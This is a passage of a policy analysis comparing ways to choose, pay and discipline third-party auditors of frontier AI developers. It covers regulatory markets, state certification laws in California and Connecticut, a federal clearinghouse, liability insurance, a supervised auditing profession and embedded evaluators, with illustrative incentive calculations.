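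ARI also objects that the limits on state laws never expire. The limits specifically cover third-party audits, so a state could not require developers to accept an auditor chosen by lot, or to pay for one through a public fund, even if the federal system was plainly producing lenient reports. Developers have good reason to want one set of rules instead of fifty, but nobody yet knows which way of hiring AI auditors works best, and a permanent ban would prevent states from finding out.

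## Other ways to choose, pay and discipline AI auditors

H.R. 9925 would let each developer choose its own auditor and would stop states from requiring anything different. Its rivals each change a different incentive:

| Design | Who would choose the auditor | Who would pay | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Developer | Developer | An auditor can lose its licence if its clients miss the government's targets |
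| Certification with legal benefits | Developer | Developer | A developer does better in court if it has had an audit |
| Clearinghouse | A neutral body | A common fund | An auditor wins no work by pleasing a developer |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premiums | An insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money |
| Supervised profession | Developer, at least at first | Developer, at least at first | A professional body can withdraw an auditor's accreditation |
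| Embedded evaluators | Developer, so far | Varies | An auditor finds out more for the same effort |

### Private regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market". The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which write their own detailed rules and tests. Every developer must buy oversight from one of them, and a regulator whose clients miss the targets can lose its licence. The case for this, as AI Frontiers summarises it, is that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that any rules they fix in advance will soon be out of date.

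The design suits harms that happen often. A government could tell the regulators of self-driving cars to keep serious crashes below a certain rate, and within a year or two it would know which had succeeded. AI catastrophes are too rare for this, so the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

There may also be too few customers to justify building a market. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government-run assessment could be more independent and faster than setting up private assessors from scratch.

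If a government does create such a market, it must be careful how it rewards the regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two kinds of reward using evolutionary game theory, in which developers and regulators gradually copy strategies that have worked well for others. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, while a "vigilant incentive" pays it unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

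Bounties fail when developers adapt to their regulator. In an invented example, the bounty is $1 million. A careful regulator spends an extra $200,000 and catches 90% of unsafe behaviour, while a careless one catches 20%. The developer knows which kind it has, so it takes risks only under the careless one.

| | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | –$200,000 | $200,000 |
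| Vigilant incentive, government discovers every miss | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Vigilant incentive, government discovers one miss in ten | $800,000 | $920,000 |

The careful regulator collects no bounties because it has deterred its client from misbehaving. A vigilant incentive rewards it for this, but in this example only if the government discovers more than one in four of the careless regulator's misses. The government would therefore still need something like Gujarat's back-checks.

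The example also assumes that the developer can't change regulators. If it can, a developer that wants to take risks will leave a careful regulator, and a regulator without clients can't earn a reward for good work.

### What a certificate is worth in court

Some states would rather persuade developers to accept audits than force them to. They offer a developer some help in court if an approved auditor has checked its model and somebody later sues over harm it caused. How much help varies widely:

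| | Status | Value in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| California, early version of SB 813 | Dropped | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
| California, final version of SB 813 | Law | The audit is relevant but does not settle the case |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law, starts October 2027 | The developer can use the certificate as evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Virginia | Study only | None yet |

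California came close to offering developers the most legal protection. Under an early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless an injured person showed otherwise. That protection was dropped, but the bill survived, although AI Frontiers wrote that it had failed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

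The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. It doesn't mention a favourable result, so a developer has less reason to want a lenient audit than under the early version. Audits are voluntary, and developers can pay IVOs market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state has until 2028 to write its criteria, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. A companion law requires anyone selling AI audits to join a state register, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

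In Connecticut, a developer can use its certificate only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the kinds of harm that the state approved the IVO to check. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), a developer loses this benefit if it acts recklessly, misleads the IVO about something important, or fails to make a correction that the IVO required. The last condition gives an IVO some power over its clients. A developer can't use the certificate when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case, so a lenient IVO can't protect its client from the government.

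Connecticut lets IVOs set more of the standard than a regulatory market would. Each applicant proposes its own targets and definition of acceptable risk, and the state's consumer protection commissioner decides whether to approve the applicant. The commissioner can later withdraw approval if a certified model causes harm because of a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts, which is probably too early for any court to have considered a certificate.

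Virginia has not decided whether to license IVOs. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a legislative commission to study the question and report by 1 November 2026. The legislature gave the commission $25,000 for the work, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

The more a certificate is worth to a developer, the more it will pay for a good result. Suppose somebody sues a developer for $500 million and has a 40% chance of winning. A legal presumption might cut this chance to 15%, and ordinary evidence of an audit to 35% (the percentages are invented). The presumption would then be worth $125 million to the developer and the ordinary evidence $25 million. A bigger reward would persuade more developers to have audits, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them, just as rules based on credit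 ratings made a good rating more valuable to bond issuers. The presumption would also cut the developer's expected damages from $200 million to $75 million, which would give it less reason to be careful.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes using such rewards only for ordinary harms and making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks. Illinois already requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. Fathom adds that a competitive market fits the voluntary part of its scheme more naturally than the compulsory part. This concession from the main promoter of IVOs is notable because H.R. 9925 would create a competitive market for the compulsory part.

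### Assigning auditors from a common pool

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay for audits from industry fees. Auditors would then have no commercial reason to please developers, but they would still be tempted to shirk, so the clearinghouse would also need something like Gujarat's back-checks and accuracy-based pay.

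Developers would choose whether to pay the clearinghouse's fees. If five developers each paid $20 million a year (an invented figure) and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Any developer could therefore pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to leave, and the incentive to do so would be strongest for the developer with the most to hide. Congress could prevent this with a compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB.

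The Federation's memo argues for a clearinghouse partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions will probably leave federal agencies less independent and less expert. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure. Officials who chose the auditors could send a lenient auditor to a company the president liked and a harsh one to a company that had criticised him. Drawing lots among qualified auditors would make this much harder. Even a well-designed clearinghouse might never start work, like the board Congress planned to assign credit rating agencies.

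Anthropic agrees that developers should not fund their own evaluators directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better in the same September announcement that it would pay Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that will lead the evaluations, is much smaller than its parent and could come to depend on Anthropic.

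### Making insurers pay for missed dangers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk loses money if its judgement is wrong. An insurer that relies on a flattering audit will charge too little and may have to pay out later, so it wants an accurate audit, whereas a developer may prefer a favourable one.

However, an insurer bears losses only up to its policy limit. Suppose a $5 million audit would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 0.2% to 0.1%. The audit would be worth $100 million a year to society, but only $1 million to an insurer liable for at most $1 billion, so the insurer would not pay for it. The insurer would gain from buying the audit only if its policy limit were above $5 billion.

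The developer might pay for the audit anyway if it expected to owe the other $99 billion. But then the incentive would come from its own liability, and compulsory insurance would add little. Insurance is most useful when the developer could not afford the damages, but in that case a low policy limit leaves most of the harm uncovered.

Supporters reply that insurers have commercial reasons to reduce risk. The Institute for Law and AI argues that an insurer with safer customers can charge lower premiums and win more business, and that after selling a policy, the insurer gains from any further fall in risk. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and devices that monitor how people drive.

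An audit might also pay for itself by preventing smaller losses. If the same $5 million audit cut the yearly chance of a $200 million claim from 5% to 3%, the insurer would save another $4 million on average and break even. But four-fifths of the insurer's savings would then come from preventing the smaller losses, so it would probably tell the auditor to concentrate on those.

Another answer is to put more private money at risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a regular return. If an agreed kind of catastrophe happened, the fund would pay out and the investors would lose their money. Regulators could require each developer to hold a minimum amount of this cover. With $1 billion of insurance and $4 billion of bonds, the audit in the example would just break even. The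 investors would still have to agree to pay for the audit, and each would prefer that the others paid. They might rely on a credit rating instead, which would bring back the problems of rating agencies.

A mutual insurer, whose customers cover one another's losses, might have a better incentive. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped firefighters get better equipment. Today, American law similarly makes all nuclear operators contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

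If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $5 billion, they would together have $25 billion at stake, and the audit would be worth $25 million a year to the group. Each developer would want its competitors to have strict auditors, although it might also try to slow them down by exaggerating the dangers they pose. The incentive Trout and Dattani describe is real, although they work for the AI Underwriting Company and so have a commercial interest in the idea.

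Today's insurance market is far from being able to do this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies a lack of information as the most basic problem. Insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist, so they can't set a sensible price. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer explicit AI cover through Google Cloud, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions. They are also aimed at businesses that use AI, and a developer's liability for a catastrophe is much harder to price.

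Insurers would therefore need good audits before they could offer the insurance that is supposed to produce them. A law could help by giving an insurer's auditor the right to inspect the developer's systems. CSIS also discusses a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which might bring insurers back into the market. But by limiting their losses, it would give them less reason to look for the worst dangers.

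### A supervised profession

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to become more like accounting, with common standards and a body that punishes bad work. Each report would state which of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit had reached:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best of current practice | Baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
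| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust | Early trials, since it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Trials later, since it is not yet feasible |

The levels would make some shirking easier to see. An auditor that tested only the public model and accepted the company's account of everything else could not honestly claim AAL-2. But the levels describe access better than effort, so they would not expose an auditor that gave up after an afternoon of trying to break the model's safeguards.

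Brundage and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules to prevent lenient reporting. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job in the industry, and people leaving the industry would have to wait before becoming auditors. The wait before joining the industry addresses the risk that evaluators might soften a report in the hope of a job at the developer, which changing who pays for audits would not solve. But long waiting periods would shrink an already tiny workforce. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would also expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, so a developer could not keep advertising an old result after changing its model.

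The government would have the final say over the standards of the proposed "auditor of auditors". If six developers each had two audits a year, this body could read all twelve files, whereas the PCAOB oversees so many audits that it can inspect only a sample. But the files would not always show how hard an auditor had tried.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but most of their proposals could begin while developers still pay the auditors. To get developers to take part, they suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy. Miles Brundage has also said insurers or investors could insist on audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

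Brundage's institute, AVERI, shows how hard it is to find money with no connection to the industry. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, Fathom, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives. Brundage says these employees want more accountability. He may well be right, but METR refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, and a body that can put an auditor out of business should probably be at least as strict.

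### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made this one of five principles for a law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of progress overall.

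An evaluator working inside the company can look for problems with less effort, so it saves less by shirking. Someone who watches a model during training and talks to the engineers may also notice a danger that nobody thought to put in a contract. But access alone doesn't protect an evaluator that writes a harsh report.

A legal duty would help with this, because a developer could no longer end access whenever it liked. The law would still have to settle who picks the evaluators and who pays them. Congress may consider these questions soon, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders have called for AI legislation. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House might resist.

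Amodei's other principles would put much more money at stake in an evaluator's findings. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and he sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify such commitments. Somebody would have to judge whether a new model was strong enough for the wait to apply. If a developer lost $50 million for each day of delay (an invented figure), a verdict that spared it a 60-day wait would save it $3 billion. An evaluator that the developer could replace would then face far more pressure than METR has so far.
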